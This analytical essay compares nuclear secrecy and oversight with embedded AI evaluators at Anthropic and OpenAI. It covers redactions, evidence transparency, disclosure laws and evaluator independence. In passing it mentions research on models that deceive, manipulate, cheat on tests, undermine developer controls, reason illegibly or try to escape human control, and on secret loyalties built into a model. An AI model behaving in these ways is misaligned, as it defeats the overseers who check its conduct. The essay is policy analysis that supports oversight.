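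The searches were part of a retreat from the openness initiative that Hazel O'Leary had begun in December 1993. Alarm about Chinese espionage in the late 1990s, and about terrorism after 2001, made disclosure politically risky. Policy has changed repeatedly even on the size of the nuclear stockpile, which Obama's administration published in 2010, Trump's stopped publishing in 2019, and Biden's resumed publishing in 2021. The number would not help anyone build a bomb, and the danger of publishing it is unlikely to have changed that often.

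Deadlines also fail when incumbents can extend them. In 1992 Congress set a deadline of October 2017 for releasing all records on President Kennedy's assassination, unless the president certified that more delay was necessary. Trump and Biden both postponed part of the release. In January 2025 Trump ordered the rest released, and in March the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages, some of which contained living people's Social Security numbers. Neither that order nor the appeal procedures of August 2026 put a deadline on Restricted Data.

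### Reviewers with legal powers

In 1988 Congress created a stronger kind of reviewer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for safety at nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, and the Senate confirms them. The board's staff have clearances, and some work at the plants full time. The board publishes its recommendations without the classified details, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. The public can therefore learn that a plutonium building might not survive an earthquake, while information about warheads stays secret.

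The board can't order repairs, and it depends on the department for information. In 2018 the department restricted what its staff and contractors could share with the board. The next year Congress amended the law to confirm the board's access. An adviser without that legal right would have had to accept the restriction or leave.

Members of Congress can also read secrets without clearances, but they usually can't tell voters what they have read. Dennis Thompson's rule is useful here because under it officials need to publish only that a secrecy policy exists and the reasons for it. The Energy Department's classification rules largely meet this standard, since anyone can read the factors that officials must weigh. The administration fails to meet it by refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models.

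### METR at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026 and began giving it to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

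Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, but it also decides which passages fall into them.

METR had worked under weaker terms on an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. They had read only the company's internal version of the risk report.

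The first results of the deeper access appeared on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." It removed far more than before, even though it had given up its veto, probably because reviewers who read only a summary learn few secrets that would need redacting.

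METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, unlike most readers of a classified report. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how the evidence fit together. This makes the redactions matter more, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently.

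In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned this 113 days after July 15. That is quick for a public review of secret evidence, but slow if a company trains a new generation of models every few months.

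METR has also reviewed a company's redactions. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and assessed, among other things, the scope of the cuts and the company's stated reasons for them. Any company that publishes a redacted report could easily allow this, since the reviewer has to publish only an opinion about the cuts.

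### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced a similar program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies model behavior; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes how models work internally. The four groups can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

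Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to study OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

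The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. But that committee belongs to the organization under review, so the public will have to trust it.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes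 it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but gives an employee who knows of a problem less reason to mention it. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. METR chooses what to look for, within agreed limits. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to read, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

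| Reviewer | Who chose it | What it may see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | President and Senate | Weapons plants and their safety information | No classified details |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | About what the company's risk teams see | Anthropic can redact preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions; limits on using what employees say |
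| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | A few models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing on internal models |

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed. Mowshowitz shares their criticism but is glad that OpenAI started the program, since nobody forced it to.

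Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but two people familiar with the talks said the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Another source said reviewers may need information to judge a model's risk that the company considers crucial intellectual property.

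Transluce's published terms set no date for releasing redacted material, but one would be easy to add. Anthropic says it made its redactions because the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason weakens as rivals make the same discoveries. A company could agree to publish the redacted evidence after a year unless it persuades an independent reviewer that the evidence would still help a rival.

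### Evidence that readers can judge for themselves

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September 2026 that third-party investigators should aim for "evidence transparency," publishing as much as they can of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust their scientific judgment.

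Cotra thinks much of the discussion about verifying companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to verify. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so investigators need to behave more like scientists looking for new evidence than auditors checking a list.

Publishing the evidence would also let companies learn from one another. Researchers at competing companies often can't share details privately, so they rely on each other's public reports, which are rarely detailed enough to copy. Scientists outside the industry could contribute too. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less from faster progress than company employees would, so they might weigh safety against speed differently.

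Readers could also evaluate reviewers who publish the evidence behind their verdicts, because another expert can check whether the evidence supports the verdict. With only the verdict, outsiders have to guess whether the reviewer is independent or captive.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make full transparency impossible. METR's report on its investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face described the methods used but did not include the prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as METR could. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of this standard, though not by METR's choice.

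A reviewer may also be unable to ask the right questions. In METR's spring 2026 review of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the companies shared internal models and a wide range of private information, then approved what METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Cotra (2026) recalls in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to justify in advance how each question related to risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it could not say "describe your training process in detail." Company lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. For months only a small group within METR could discuss them, and when more colleagues could, they raised many new considerations.

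These restrictions resemble need-to-know rules. They work if the reviewer already knows where the danger is, but a reviewer often needs access to find that out.

### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed opening almost all AI research to everyone, as part of an agreement between the United States and China to develop AI slowly. Under "total research transparency," anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and experimental results. Anyone could also pay to run the same experiments as the companies' researchers. The model weights would stay secret, even from those researchers. Data could leave the research centers only at about one megabyte per second, so a thief would need nearly twelve days to remove one terabyte of weights, and the public would have a copy of everything that left.

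Cotra finds the idea attractive because outsiders would not have to predict which information will matter. A government also would not need to write a rule for every case, since researchers at rival companies would see a dangerous practice and complain about it. A company would find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that an army relies on. The proposal would also reduce the incentive to race, because a company would gain little from a discovery that its competitors saw the same day.

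The drawback is that dangerous methods would spread. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that about 67 percent of progress in methods would leak to secret projects under its plan. If companies and inspectors kept the research behind a security barrier and published redacted reports, the figure would be about 47 percent. The barrier would not prevent more leaks because researchers would remember what they learned when they went home. If they could not leave or communicate with anyone outside, the figure would be about 14 percent. The group thinks bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Its plan would limit the damage from leaks by slowing the discovery of new methods, so there would be less to leak.

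This reasoning depends heavily on the agreement. If both governments can find and stop large secret projects, a leaked method is less useful to anyone who wants to cheat. Without an agreement, publication would help every developer go faster, including the least careful. Companies would also lose very valuable property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects governments will have to settle for something weaker that relies on outside auditors. Patel's rule, that a company must release a model before using it to build the next one, is also weaker because it would open the model, but not the methods, to the public.

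### Disclosure and whistleblower laws

California and the European Union now require AI companies to make some disclosures. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office within fifteen days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models. The public can't get the incident reports or these summaries through the state's public records law, so the state reviews them instead.

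A California company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements apply Thompson's rule to a company. The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Someone who discovers the danger while doing another job has weaker protection.

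The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and evaluate their models. It can appoint independent experts as evaluators, so a company can't limit the review to people it likes. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the Act since the same month. But regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may still learn little beyond their conclusions.

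Whistleblower laws are useful because they don't depend on the company's choice of reviewer or on the reviewer asking the right question. But they are a poor substitute for routine review, because an employee has to notice a problem, recognize that it is serious, and risk their career to report it.

### Whether reviewers join the incumbents

In September 2026, before METR's staff had moved in, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argued that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR also had too few people, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

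Since then, METR has done two things that a fully captive reviewer would not have done. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had already passed a warning threshold, and it told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence. But METR still agreed that the risk was low, and outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer with no ties to the company would have reached the same conclusion from the redacted evidence.

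The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. AI companies can choose their evaluators and turn others away. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Even public officials with secure powers can become deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been reluctant to challenge the banks.

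Money and careers also put pressure on evaluators. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, to its credit, but few evaluators could ignore the possibility of such an offer. Reuters also reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator with only one company to study would depend on it more and have nothing to compare it with.

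The nuclear safety board suggests a remedy in which someone other than the incumbents appoints the reviewer and the reviewer's access is written into law. Judge Warren's offer of mediation in the Progressive case was similar in that each side would have named some of the candidates. Anthropic has said it will propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A company that wants credible reviewers has good reason to let others choose them, because their approval is less convincing when the company picks them itself.

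### Whether more readers mean more leaks

The opposite objection is that every reviewer is another person who could leak the secret. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, was cleared to work at Los Alamos. How much risk reviewers add depends on how many people already know the secret. If 3,000 employees can see a company's methods, six evaluators add 0.2 percent to that number and would have to be extraordinarily careless to add much danger. The same six would add half again to a group of only a dozen. The objection is strong when very few people know a secret and weak when a small team reviews a large company.

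The Progressive case is a rough test of giving outsiders access to secrets. Dozens of people on the defense side and in the courts received clearances, but the secret came out through Charles Hansen, who had no clearance.

On November 27, 2026, a British parliamentary committee asked for METR's unredacted report on Anthropic so that it could see the evidence behind METR's assessment. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused the request on December 4, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that withholding it makes METR's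 work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He conceded there was a case for not publishing commercial information, but argued that a company could still show it to legislators. Anthropic's stated reason doesn't address that point unless the company expects the committee to leak the report or lose it to hackers. Hacking is a reasonable worry, since a parliamentary office is easier to break into than a secure data center. But Anthropic could let the members read the report in a guarded room without taking a copy away, as legislatures often do with secret documents.
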